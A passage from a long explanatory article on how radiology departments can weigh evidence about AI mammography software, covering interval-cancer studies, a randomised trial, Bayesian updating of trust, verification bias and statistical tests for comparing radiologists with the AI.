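| Reading error | 17% | 90% |
| Minimal signs, actionable | 26% | 89% |
| Minimal signs, not actionable | 22% | 72% |
| Occult | 24% | 69% |
| True interval | 6% | 50% |
| Technical error | 5% | not reported |

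The software flagged nearly all the cancers that a radiologist could have caught, but it correctly marked the location of only 35% to 68% of cancers across the three visible classes. It also flagged 69% of the occult cancers, which nobody could see on the mammogram, but marked the correct location in only 22%.

In *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Bahl, Langarica and colleagues (2025) credited the software only if two radiologists agreed that its mark was on the cancer. Lunit's software marked the right spot in 73 (32.6%) of 224 tomosynthesis scans that preceded an interval cancer. The tumours it marked were larger at surgery than those it missed (37 mm compared with 22 mm) and had more often spread to the lymph nodes. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, Bahl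 said that the software may be better at detecting aggressive tumours, or that these cancers may already have been advanced at the time of the screen.

A 2026 review by Yu and others found that estimates of the share of interval cancers AI could identify ranged from about 5% to 78%, according to UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*. Much of this range could come from how detections are counted rather than from the software. The software gave a raised score to 59% of the cancers that Moshina and colleagues reviewed, but correctly marked only 35%. Counting a correct mark only when the sign was clear enough that a radiologist might have recalled the woman gives 22%, and counting it only when missing the sign was a plain reading error gives 11%. Any of these four percentages could be reported as the share of interval cancers that the AI "detected".

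The share of cancers the AI flags also depends on its threshold. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a Cambridge study of 514 interval cancers. The software flagged 35% of the cancers at a threshold that left 89% of normal mammograms unflagged, and 24% at one that left 96% unflagged. At both thresholds, about three-quarters of the flagged cancers were marked in the right place, so the software flagged and correctly located roughly 26% of all the cancers at the first threshold and 18% at the second.

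### Why these figures don't show what would have happened

A study of interval cancers alone leaves out the healthy women whom the software would also have flagged. In the Norwegian data from Larsen and colleagues, 32% of all mammograms had a Transpara score of 8 or higher, the threshold Yu and colleagues used for a flag. If scores at the American hospital followed the same pattern, the software would have flagged about 59,000 of the 184,935 mammograms. About 100 of those would have been interval cancers, many with the mark in the wrong place. At the stricter threshold of 10, the software still flagged about 133 Norwegian mammograms without cancer for every interval cancer.

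Bahl and colleagues tested their software on 333 normal scans from healthy women, and it flagged 14% of them. The American hospital had 8 interval cancers per 10,000 mammograms. At these rates, for every 10,000 women screened, the software would locate two or three interval cancers and flag about 1,400 healthy women.

These studies also leave out the radiologist's decision. A correct mark prevents an interval cancer only if the radiologist acts on it and further tests confirm the cancer. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the pairs of readers recalled only about a quarter of the flagged women who later had an interval cancer. If radiologists acted on one in three of the correct marks in the tomosynthesis study, interval cancers would fall by at most about 11%, rather than by a third.

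A randomised trial avoids both problems because it compares what happens to women screened in two different ways. The largest is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose main result appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software's output determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the radiologists could use its findings as they read. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other group.

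Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than without AI. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, a 12% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20. But the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

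The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, which works out to about 338 and 262 cancers found at screening. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so most of the extra ones would probably have come to light later or, in some cases, never have caused harm. Chance could also explain part of the gap.

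The trial is still much better evidence for AI-supported screening than the retrospective studies. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with a higher false-alarm rate, and UCLA Health reports that the screening workload fell by 44.3%. But a radiologist can't use a trial like this to determine whether a particular dismissed mark was correct, which requires reviewing the case.

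### Sorting the mammogram case

In the invented case, the software was right for a good reason if its original mark overlaps the cancer, preferably in both views, and blinded readers pick out the same spot. In a similar real case from RSNA, a 41-year-old woman had a normal screening result and found a lump in her left breast ten months later. When researchers ran the software on the old images, it marked distorted tissue in both views, with scores of 81 and 75, and the cancer was in that area. If the review of the invented case ends this way, the radiologist either missed a clear sign or made a debatable decision about a subtle one.

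The software was right by luck if its mark was somewhere else in the left breast. A 57-year-old woman in the study by Moshina and colleagues had a visible mass that two radiologists had passed as normal. The software gave her examination a raised score but marked a different place. If the radiologists had recalled her because of that mark, further tests might have found the cancer and she would have benefited, even though the software had missed the mass too.

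The AI's mark is harder to judge when it is on the right spot but no blind reader sees anything there. Moshina and colleagues had one such case, a 63-year-old woman whose cancer appeared two years later exactly where the software had put a mark in one view. In the older study by Koch and colleagues, 37 of the 120 cancers were like this. The software may have responded to a pattern too faint for people to see, or the mark may have landed there by chance. A single case can't show which explanation is right, so a department should record it as unexplained rather than as a success.

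The software may also have been right about the woman's risk without having found a lesion. Some systems, such as Mirai, estimate risk directly. According to RSNA, the 20% of women with the highest Mirai scores included 222 of 524 women who later had an interval cancer (42.4%), about twice the share expected by chance. In one study described by UCLA Health, 23.1% of women who later had an interval cancer already had the highest risk score three screening rounds before diagnosis, and 39.4% had it on the last mammogram.

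If the software gave the hypothetical woman's examination a high score but marked harmless tissue, the radiologist was right about the spot, and the software was right that she was more likely than average to develop cancer. Looking at the spot again would not have helped her, but an ultrasound or MRI scan of the whole breast might have. It is not yet clear when doctors should offer such scans based on a score alone, since they also lead to false alarms and treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

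## How much one correct AI reading should change trust

Suppose the review of the invented case confirms that the software's original mark was on the cancer. That is evidence about how often the AI is right when it alone flags something, how many of the radiologist's misses the AI would catch, and how good the radiologist is at finding this kind of cancer. Each of these is estimated from a different set of cases. This case is one of hundreds of flags that only the AI raised, so it may barely change the first estimate. But it is also one of perhaps a dozen cancers that the radiologist has missed, so it can change the second a good deal.

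### Adding one case to the record

Suppose the department has followed up 200 earlier AI-only flags and found a cancer at the mark in 4 of them, or 2.0%. With the new case, the total rises to 5 of 201, or 2.5%.

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, sets out the general form. A beta distribution describes what someone believes about a rate, using two numbers, a and b, that work like past successes and failures. If y of the next n cases are successes, then

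new estimate = (a + y) ÷ (a + b + n)

The sum a + b is the prior effective sample size, the number of past cases that the earlier belief is equivalent to. Here it is 200, so one more case makes very little difference.

With only 4 successes in the record, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 0.5% and 4.3%. A fifth success changes that range to about 0.8% to 5.0%. The new case raises the best estimate above the 2% recall threshold used earlier, but both ranges include 2%, so the department needs more cases before it changes its recall policy.

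A radiologist with no record might start with a = 1 and b = 1, which gives an estimate of 50%. One success raises it to 67%. The jump is large because the starting values carry the weight of only two cases. For screening, 50% is also a poor starting point, because cancer is so rare that most findings flagged by only one reader are false alarms.

Short runs of success have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Someone who initially put the chance of a correct suggestion at 50% would have raised it to 92% after the first 10, but only 70% of the remaining suggestions were correct.

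The update also assumes that the case was a success. If the radiologist knows only that the mark and the cancer were in the same breast, the chance that the mark was on the cancer is about two in three. The case then counts as about two-thirds of a success, and the estimate rises to 2.3%.

### Where the earlier record should come from

The best starting point is the department's own follow-up, because it covers the same patients, X-ray machines and operating threshold. A department that has just bought its software has to use figures from published studies, and those figures vary widely.

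In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the AI software Transpara to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 German women. The software sent 861 women to the consensus discussion whom neither radiologist had flagged, and 10 of them had cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers a German programme in which software warned radiologists when they called a highly suspicious mammogram normal. The radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

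| Source | Flags | Cancers | Share | Why the rate may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 19 | 1.0% | Misses cancers among the flags that readers dismissed |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 10 | 1.2% | Misses cancers among the flags that readers dismissed |
| Warren and colleagues | 2,400 | 93 | 3.9% | Covers only dismissed flags, many with the mark in the wrong place |
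| *Nationwide real-world implementation* | 2,233 | 204 | 9.1% | Uses a strict threshold, and another radiologist may have flagged some of the women |

Different thresholds probably explain much of the range. The warning appeared for only 1.5% of mammograms in the nationwide programme, whereas the software in the study by Lehnen and colleagues flagged 8%. A department whose software flags 8% of women should therefore not start from 9.1%.

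Figures borrowed from elsewhere usually deserve less weight than local ones. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which combines data from two drug trials, gives two reasons for discounting old data that also apply here: a large old data set can overwhelm a smaller, newer one, and the two may have been collected under different conditions. Even with two machines from the same manufacturer, Hologic, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on the older one.

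A common way to discount old data is to multiply the past successes and failures by a factor between 0 and 1, as *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does for medical trials. Suppose a department borrows the 10 cancers in 861 flags and then has one success of its own. At full weight, the estimate goes from 1.2% to 1.3%. If the old data count for a tenth, it goes to 2.3%, and if they count for a hundredth, it goes to 11%. *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* (Whitehead, Wason and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in planning trials, where the sample size responds so unevenly to the discount that experts find it hard to suggest sensible values. A department should therefore try several discounts. If one case changes its policy only under the heaviest discount, the change is due mostly to the choice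 of discount.

Discounting doesn't correct a rate that was wrong for the department. In a poster on drug trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that discounting methods reduce the weight of the old data but keep the old effect size. Suppose a department borrows the 9.1% at a tenth of its weight, and then 2 of its own first 200 flags are right. Its estimate is still 5.3%, although its own record is 1%. The department should have lowered the borrowed rate to suit its threshold before giving it any weight.

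The department should also choose its starting figures before it reviews the case. Otherwise, a radiologist who has just learned of a missed cancer may be swayed by shock when choosing among published rates. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, tells drug companies to specify and justify their starting figures in advance.

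### Remembering only the successes

When the AI has marked a cancer, the case is discussed at meetings and the radiologist remembers it, but nobody has a reason to look again at a healthy woman's mammogram that the AI marked by mistake.

Suppose the radiologist remembers 10 such successes on top of the original 4 in 200. Adding only those 10 gives 14 out of 210, or 6.7%, more than three times the original estimate. But if they came from 500 flags, the other 490 should be counted too. The record is then 14 out of 700, or 2.0%, the same as the original estimate. The 10 successes, though real, are therefore no reason to trust the AI's lone flags more than before.

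The same problem affects the invented case. It came to the radiologist's attention because the woman developed cancer, and the software may have raised 50 other lone flags since the department last updated its figures. If none of those 50 led to a cancer, the record is 5 out of 251, or 2.0%, instead of 2.5%. (Some of the 50 may still turn out to be right, so the department has to wait before counting them as failures.)

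*Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* describes how surgeons can mistake rare flukes for reliable patterns. It recommends reviewing good outcomes as well as complications. For a radiologist, that means reviewing the missed cancer and the rightly dismissed AI flags in the same meeting.

### How many of the radiologist's misses the AI would catch

The AI can catch half of the cancers that the radiologist misses and still be wrong in 98% of the cases that only it flags. To estimate the share of missed cancers that the AI catches, the radiologist needs a list of those cancers that records whether the AI flagged each one.

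Suppose the radiologist thinks the AI catches either 50% or 20% of these misses, and considers the two equally likely. A catch is 2.5 times as probable if the true figure is 50% (0.5 ÷ 0.2), so the odds in favor of 50% rise from 1:1 to 2.5:1. One catch raises the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 71%.

A cancer that both missed points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. After two catches and three joint misses, the odds are

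2.5² × 0.625³ = 1.53

and the probability is 60%. The radiologist is less confident in the AI after five cases than after one, despite having seen it succeed twice. About two joint misses cancel out one catch, and joint misses are easy to overlook, because nobody has a reason to ask about the software when it marked nothing.

Published figures suggest that both hypotheses are realistic, depending on the threshold. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that software set to flag the 3% of mammograms with the highest scores flagged 344 of 1,812 Norwegian interval cancers (19%). *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that, for 66 of the 148 cancers that radiologists had missed (45%), the software did not rule out the mammogram as normal, which requires much less suspicion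 than flagging it.

A radiologist who considers the lower figure three times as likely as the higher one would raise the probability of the higher figure from 25% to 45% after one catch. That is still a large change, but it has little effect on what to do about the next flag, so the catch supports using the AI more than deferring to it. In the screening example, the reader misses 15 cancers and the AI wrongly flags 661 healthy women. A radiologist who began by considering the two figures equally likely would raise the chance that a lone flag is right from about 0.8% to 0.9%.

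### What one miss shows about the radiologist

Even good radiologists miss cancers, and some cancers are invisible on a mammogram. Suppose that of every 100 cancers, a strong reader misses 20 and a weak reader misses 40, and that 10 of each reader's misses are invisible cancers. The weak reader is then twice as likely to miss a cancer. If review shows that the cancer was visible, the weak reader was three times as likely to miss it, because the weak reader misses 30 visible cancers and the strong reader 10. If the cancer was invisible, both readers would have missed it, so the miss is no evidence about skill.

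If a radiologist was equally likely to be strong or weak before the miss, the probability that they are weak is therefore 67% after it. The review then raises that to 75% if the cancer was visible, or lowers it to 50% if it wasn't. Few departments would start from even odds. If 1 in 10 radiologists is weak, missing a visible cancer raises the probability only from 10% to 25%.

The review matters because so many interval cancers leave no visible trace, including more than two-thirds of those that Subelack and colleagues reviewed.

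### A wrong outcome is not always a bad decision

Suppose the chance of cancer after a flag is 1% and the recall threshold is 2%. Dismissing the flag is the right decision, even though it misses a cancer once in 100 times. A radiologist who dismisses 100 such flags makes the right decision each time but has a 63% chance of missing at least one cancer.

People find it hard to judge decisions this way. In 1988, Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, but their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated that experiment with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. His doctor chose an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale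 from −3 to 3, participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

Doctors, too, judge reasoning more favourably when the patient does well. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to mark the reasoning in six written cases out of 10. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient recovered. With a pass mark of 6, the average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

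In both versions, the trainee failed to consider a second possible diagnosis, and the good outcome partly hid that mistake. The same can happen in screening. In the example above, a radiologist who dismisses every AI mark without looking will be right 99% of the time, and nobody will complain until a missed cancer appears.

The outcome can be relevant to judging the decision. If a reviewer doesn't know whether the radiologist checked the mark, a missed cancer makes it somewhat more likely that the radiologist didn't. But the participants in both experiments already knew what the doctor had known and done, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the outcome. In the invented case, the radiologist looked again before dismissing the mark, so any fair criticism would concern what the radiologist saw there or how well they estimated the risk.

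### When one case should change a lot

One case can justify a large change in trust if it would be very unlikely without some particular fault. The clearest example is a radiologist missing a plainly visible lesion. Suppose 5% of radiologists have a blind spot for masses in one part of the breast and miss half of the obvious ones there, while the rest miss 2%. One such miss is 25 times as likely from a radiologist with the blind spot, so it raises the probability that the radiologist has it from 5% to 57%.

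The department can test this without waiting for more missed cancers by giving the radiologist ten old mammograms with obvious masses in that area, mixed with normal ones. Someone who misses half of such masses would find all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. Until the test is done, the radiologist should trust their own second look less in that part of the breast, because in the invented case they looked twice and missed the cancer both times.

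Repeated misses of the same type can also justify a larger change in trust. Lehnen and colleagues found that the software flagged 33 of 36 cancers that appeared as architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern), compared with 24 for the average radiologist. For lobular cancers, which start in the milk-producing glands, the software flagged 13 of 14 and the average radiologist 7. If the missed cancer in the invented case was a distortion, and the radiologist has missed others, the department should keep a separate count of the software's flags for distortions.

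Suppose 20 of the 200 earlier flags were on distortions and 2 of those were correct. The new case raises the share of correct flags for distortions from 10% to 14% (3 of 21), while the share for all other flags is 1.1% (2 of 180). Splitting the record by type of finding changes the radiologist's decisions more than the new case does, because with a 2% threshold the radiologist should now recall women with flagged distortions and dismiss most of the other flags.

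But every case belongs to many groups. This one could be grouped by the woman's age (58), the small size of the mark, or its location in the left breast. If the department divides the record in enough ways, it can always find a group in which the AI looks impressive. A separate count is justified when there was evidence before the case for treating the group separately, as there is for distortions, or when there is a reason to expect the same miss again.

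Sometimes the case itself shows why radiologists missed a cancer. *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives an example of anchoring, in which a radiologist relies too heavily on an earlier interpretation. In 2015, a radiologist judged specks of calcium in a 43-year-old woman's breast to be benign. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that the specks had slowly increased. An MRI scan showed a mass in an area that earlier readers had considered stable, and a biopsy confirmed cancer in the milk ducts.

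If the radiologist in the invented case dismissed the mark because an old report called the spot harmless, they could make the same mistake with any woman who has an old report. The radiologist can start comparing the old and new images directly, without waiting for a second missed cancer. This would be worthwhile even if findings flagged only by the AI were no more reliable than before.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

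A radiologist can also find a cancer that the AI confidently calls normal. Lehnen and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman whose mammogram the software scored 2 out of 10. One of the two radiologists flagged it, and she had a triple-negative cancer, which lacks the three main targets for drug treatment and is often aggressive.

Such an error should count as one case, just like a success, but an unexpected result changes an estimate more than an expected one. If the software has flagged 40 of 50 cancers, catching another raises its estimated sensitivity from 80% to 80.4%, while missing one lowers it to 78.4%, four times as far. For lone flags, a success changes the estimate more than an error does. If 4 of 200 lone flags have been correct, another false alarm lowers the rate from 2% to 1.99%, while a success raises it to 2.49%, about fifty times as far.

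*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites experiments in which people's trust in automation fell more after a failure than it rose after a success. This asymmetry is reasonable when people expect the system to be right.

An error is more informative about the AI's score when the AI was confident. Suppose the department has followed 5,000 women with scores of 1 or 2 and found one cancer. A second cancer would double the rate, but only to 0.04%, so a low score would still be reassuring for most women. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an overconfident AI. In the model fitted to their responses, errors changed their general trust more than correct answers did (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). This makes sense because a confident error is the best evidence of overconfidence.

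The difficulty of the case also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that errors on easy tasks would reduce people's reliance on an AI more than errors on hard tasks, because they are more surprising. If the software gives a low score to a mass that any radiologist would see, the department should suspect a recurring fault, such as an inability to process images from a new machine properly. The department should test the software on similar images, as it would test a radiologist who had missed the same mass.

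An aggressive cancer that the AI missed may do far more harm than a slow-growing one that the radiologist missed. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly, while 4 of the 13 it missed were triple-negative. That difference in harm belongs in the recall threshold, which is already set by weighing the harm of a missed cancer against that of a needless work-up. A radiologist who also counts the worse case as two or three cases in the record is counting the harm twice.

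## Building a track record from many disagreements

One confirmed success barely changes the estimate of how often the AI is right when it flags something the radiologist doesn't. A better estimate requires hundreds of disagreements with known outcomes, and the way a department selects and follows up those cases can distort the estimate more than chance does.

### What to record

A department should record both the findings that only the AI flagged and those that only the reader flagged. If there are too many disagreements to follow up, it can take a random sample, but it should not choose cases because they look interesting. Each entry should include both verdicts, the AI's score and marks, the software version and threshold, the scanner and the eventual outcome.

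The radiologist has to record a verdict before seeing the AI's output. Lehnen and colleagues ensured this by hiding the software's results from the radiologists until the consensus meeting. If the radiologist sees the output first, as in the LungIMPACT trial, a case where the AI changed the radiologist's mind looks like an agreement.

Many departments only have a button for accepting or rejecting the AI's output. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports 8,406 such responses from 33 users in Moscow, who disagreed with the software 20.8% of the time. These responses measure how often users rejected the output, but not how often those rejections were correct.

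### Following up the dismissed flags

Suppose the software raises 500 lone flags. The radiologists recall 25 of the women, and 6 of those 25 (24%) have cancer. The department then follows the other 475, whose flags the radiologists dismissed, and 5 turn out to have had cancer at the marked spot. The software was right in 11 of 500 cases, or 2.2%.

Like the 22% in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the 24% covers only the women whose marks the radiologists found convincing, and here it is about 11 times the true figure. Counting all the dismissed women as healthy would give 6 in 500, or 1.2%, about half the true figure. This is verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called "selective labels".

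Statisticians can correct for verification bias if the choice of whom to test depended only on recorded information. But a radiologist recalls a woman partly because of how the marked spot looked, which is rarely recorded, so it is safer to find out what happened to the women who were not recalled.

The best way to find out whether a patient had cancer is to link the record to a cancer registry, which lists diagnoses across a region or country, including those made at other hospitals. Only 7 of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* linked women with a normal screening result to a registry. Local records can miss cancers. Kelly and colleagues found that some screening services' databases had incomplete data on interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate.

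Follow-up should last at least until the next screening round, which comes after two years in Norway and three in Britain. The number of cancers counted depends on the length of follow-up. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that the share of women with cancer was 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at the screen, and 0.71% to 1.22% in those that followed women for one or two years. The department should count women it cannot trace as unknown, not as healthy. If it could trace only 400 of the 475 women and found the 5 cancers among them, it should expect about 6 in the whole group.

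Somebody still has to compare the software's mark with the cancer, though only for the few women with a diagnosis.

Even with complete follow-up, 11 cancers in 500 flags give a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.9% for the cancer rate. That range includes the 2% recall threshold from the earlier examples, so the department can't yet be confident that recalling all these women would be worthwhile.

### Checking cases that both called normal

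A log of disagreements leaves out every cancer that the radiologist and the AI both missed. In screening, linking patient records to a cancer registry can reveal these without anyone re-reading a mammogram. No registry lists small clots in the lung, so a department that wants to count missed clots has to re-read some of the scans that both called normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check for software that reports normal X-rays on its own, in which radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays.

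*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) explains how to count the sampled cases. The software in the paper searches health records for signs that breast cancer has returned, but the calculation also works for scans. Reviewers check everyone the software flagged and a random sample of the rest, then multiply each miss in the sample by the number of patients it represents.

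Suppose the radiologist and the AI both call 8,000 CT scans clear of clots. A specialist re-reads a random 400 and finds 2 missed clots. Each scan in the sample represents 20, so the best estimate is 40 missed clots. If the AI also flagged 1,000 confirmed clots and missed 60 that the radiologist found, its estimated sensitivity is 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%. Counting only the 2 clots found in the sample, instead of the estimated 40, would give 1,000 out of 1,062, or 94%.

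The error can be much larger. Across 162 simulated scenarios, Tang and colleagues found that unweighted analysis overestimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and underestimated specificity by 38. Weighting removes this bias but not the uncertainty of a small sample. Two clots in 400 scans could mean anywhere from about 5 to 140 in all 8,000. If the specialist had found none, Tang and colleagues' formula for that case would still allow for up to about 70.

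### Testing who finds more cancers

McNemar's test compares two readers on the same patients and uses only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose the department has confirmed 40 cancers that either the radiologist or the AI flagged, but not both. The AI flagged 26 of them and the radiologist 14. If the two were equally sensitive, each of these cancers would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

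z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is 26 and c is 14, so z is 1.90. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two readers were equally good. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compare several ways to calculate it. They consider the exact version, which gives 0.08 here, too cautious and recommend a version called mid-p, which gives 0.06.

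Neither value is strong evidence that the AI finds more cancers. The 95% interval for its share of the disputed cancers is about 50% to 78%, so the AI might find no more of them than the radiologist, or it might find more than three times as many.

Disagreements need separate statistical tests for patients with and without the disease, because a flag raised by only the radiologist or only the AI is correct if the patient has cancer and an error otherwise. In data from Lehnen and colleagues, the two groups gave opposite results. The software found 23 cancers that the average radiologist missed, and the radiologist found 8.5 that the software missed (the half comes from averaging over readers), a difference that clearly favours the software (p = 0.01). But the software also flagged about 1,121 healthy women, compared with about 799 for the average radiologist. This difference favours the radiologist,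 with z at least 7 however much the two sets of flagged women overlap.

If Lehnen and colleagues had counted all the women together, they would have found the software right in at most 42% of disagreements. A reader might conclude that the radiologist was better and miss that the software found more cancers while the radiologist raised fewer false alarms.

### How long the record takes

Suppose the AI truly finds 65% of the cancers that only one of the two flags. A department would need about 85 such cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the usual 5% significance level.

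The study by Lehnen and colleagues had one such case for every 490 women screened, so collecting 85 would require screening about 41,000 women. Their screening unit examined 15,356 women in roughly seven months and would need about 19 months. Ten radiologists shared the work, with two reading each mammogram, so one radiologist relying only on their own readings would need nearly eight years. Counting interval cancers would add at least two years to either figure.

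Collecting enough disagreements takes longer when the radiologist and the AI tend to miss the same cancers. In the earlier screening example, these shared misses leave only 9 women in 10,000 with a cancer that just one of the two flags, so collecting 85 such cases would take more than twice as many women. A department rarely knows this rate in advance, but it can recalculate the number of women it needs partway through, as *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* proposes.

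The answer comes much sooner when the finding is common. In the embolism example, the radiologist and the AI would disagree on 294 of the 1,500 clots in 10,000 patients if their errors were independent, so about 2,900 scans would be enough.

Recalculating the p-value every month and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 produces false positives far more often than 1 time in 20, because each check is another chance to get a misleading result. A sequential probability-ratio test allows a check after every case. The department starts at 1 and multiplies by 1.3 (0.65 ÷ 0.5) for each cancer that only the AI found, and by 0.7 (0.35 ÷ 0.5) for each that only the radiologist found. With limits chosen to keep the same error rates, the department concludes that the AI finds more cancers if the product reaches 32, and stops looking for an advantage of this size if it falls to 0.2.

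Suppose the AI was right about 26 of the cancers on which it and the radiologist disagreed, and the radiologist was right about 14. This result is 6.2 times as likely if the AI's true share is 65% as it is if the share is 50%. That isn't strong enough evidence to stop the test, so the department should continue collecting cases. If the true share is 65%, this sequential test needs about 54 cancers on average, compared with 85 for a test with a fixed sample size.

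### Splitting the record into groups

An overall result can hide large differences between patients. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the software's advantage came from slow-growing tumours. It found 16.5 of these that the average radiologist missed, while the average radiologist found 3.5 that the software missed. For the other invasive cancers, the counts were 3 and 4.

The comparison can also change with the patient's history. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software flagged 7.1% of women attending their first screening, while the first human reader flagged 11.8%. Among women who had attended before, the software flagged more than the reader did, probably in part because the reader could see earlier mammograms. On emergency brain scans, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that software was more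 sensitive to bleeding in patients with neurological symptoms but more specific in those with injuries.

The record should include the scanner's make and software version, because image processing affects the images the AI receives. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists at least nine software versions for Hologic mammography machines.

AI scores can also separate useful flags from poor ones. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among women whose only flags from the software were for specks of calcium scoring below 75 out of 100. The researchers noticed this pattern after collecting the data, so a department should check that it holds in new cases before ignoring such flags.

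Splitting the record soon leaves too few cases in each group. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in every group. A small group can instead borrow information from the whole record:

group estimate = (successes in the group + k × overall rate) ÷ (flags in the group + k)

This is the beta-binomial update again, with the overall record as a starting point that counts as much as k flags. Suppose 2.2% of all lone flags are right, but 2 of the 20 from a new scanner were right, or 10%. With k = 100, the estimate for the new scanner is 3.5%. If 20 of 200 had been right, also 10%, the estimate would be 7.4%, because the scanner's own record would count for more.

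The right k depends on how much the groups' true rates differ. A value of 100 suits groups whose true rates typically lie about 1.5 percentage points from the overall 2.2%. A statistical model can estimate this spread from the data, but only if there are enough groups. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, fitted such a model to how often radiographers at one site and senior trainee radiologists at another accepted an AI's findings. Each site had only four readers, so the estimates of the spread between readers were very uncertain. A department with three scanners would have the same problem and should try several values of k.

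### When old cases stop counting

A new software version can make the old record misleading. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 58 rose to the highest score of 10 with the newer version, and 11 fell from 10 to a lower score. McNemar's test, which can compare two versions as well as two readers, gives a z of 5.7, far beyond what chance would explain. Among the interval cancers, however, about as many dropped as rose.

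The newer version was therefore better mainly at detecting cancers that the radiologists had already found. This could still help a radiologist working alone, since one of the two radiologists had called the mammogram normal in 23 of the 58 cases. But a better version won't necessarily catch more of the cancers that a department's radiologists miss.

A department that waits for outcomes may always be judging software it no longer uses, because follow-up can take longer than a version stays in use. For example, the newer Transpara became available to clinics in December 2024, but women screened with the older version just before then would not complete two years of follow-up until late 2026.

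Running the old images through a new version of the AI can avoid restarting the track record, since the patients' outcomes haven't changed. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,960 head CT scans from 2020 to 2022, comparing the current version of a program that detects bleeding with the original. The rerun shows what the new version would have flagged, but not how radiologists would have responded to its marks.

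A change of threshold does less damage if the department has kept the scores, because it can recount old cases under the new threshold, including those of women the software would now flag for the first time. The recount should exclude cases that helped to choose the threshold, because the threshold already suits them. Warren and colleagues removed all the screens of women whose images the developer had used to choose the threshold, 10,000 cases at each centre.

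When the patients or scanners change, it takes judgement to decide how much earlier cases should count. If a screening service starts inviting younger women, its earlier cases are still useful for estimates about older women, but they should count for less, or not at all, in estimates about the younger women.

### Detecting a change early

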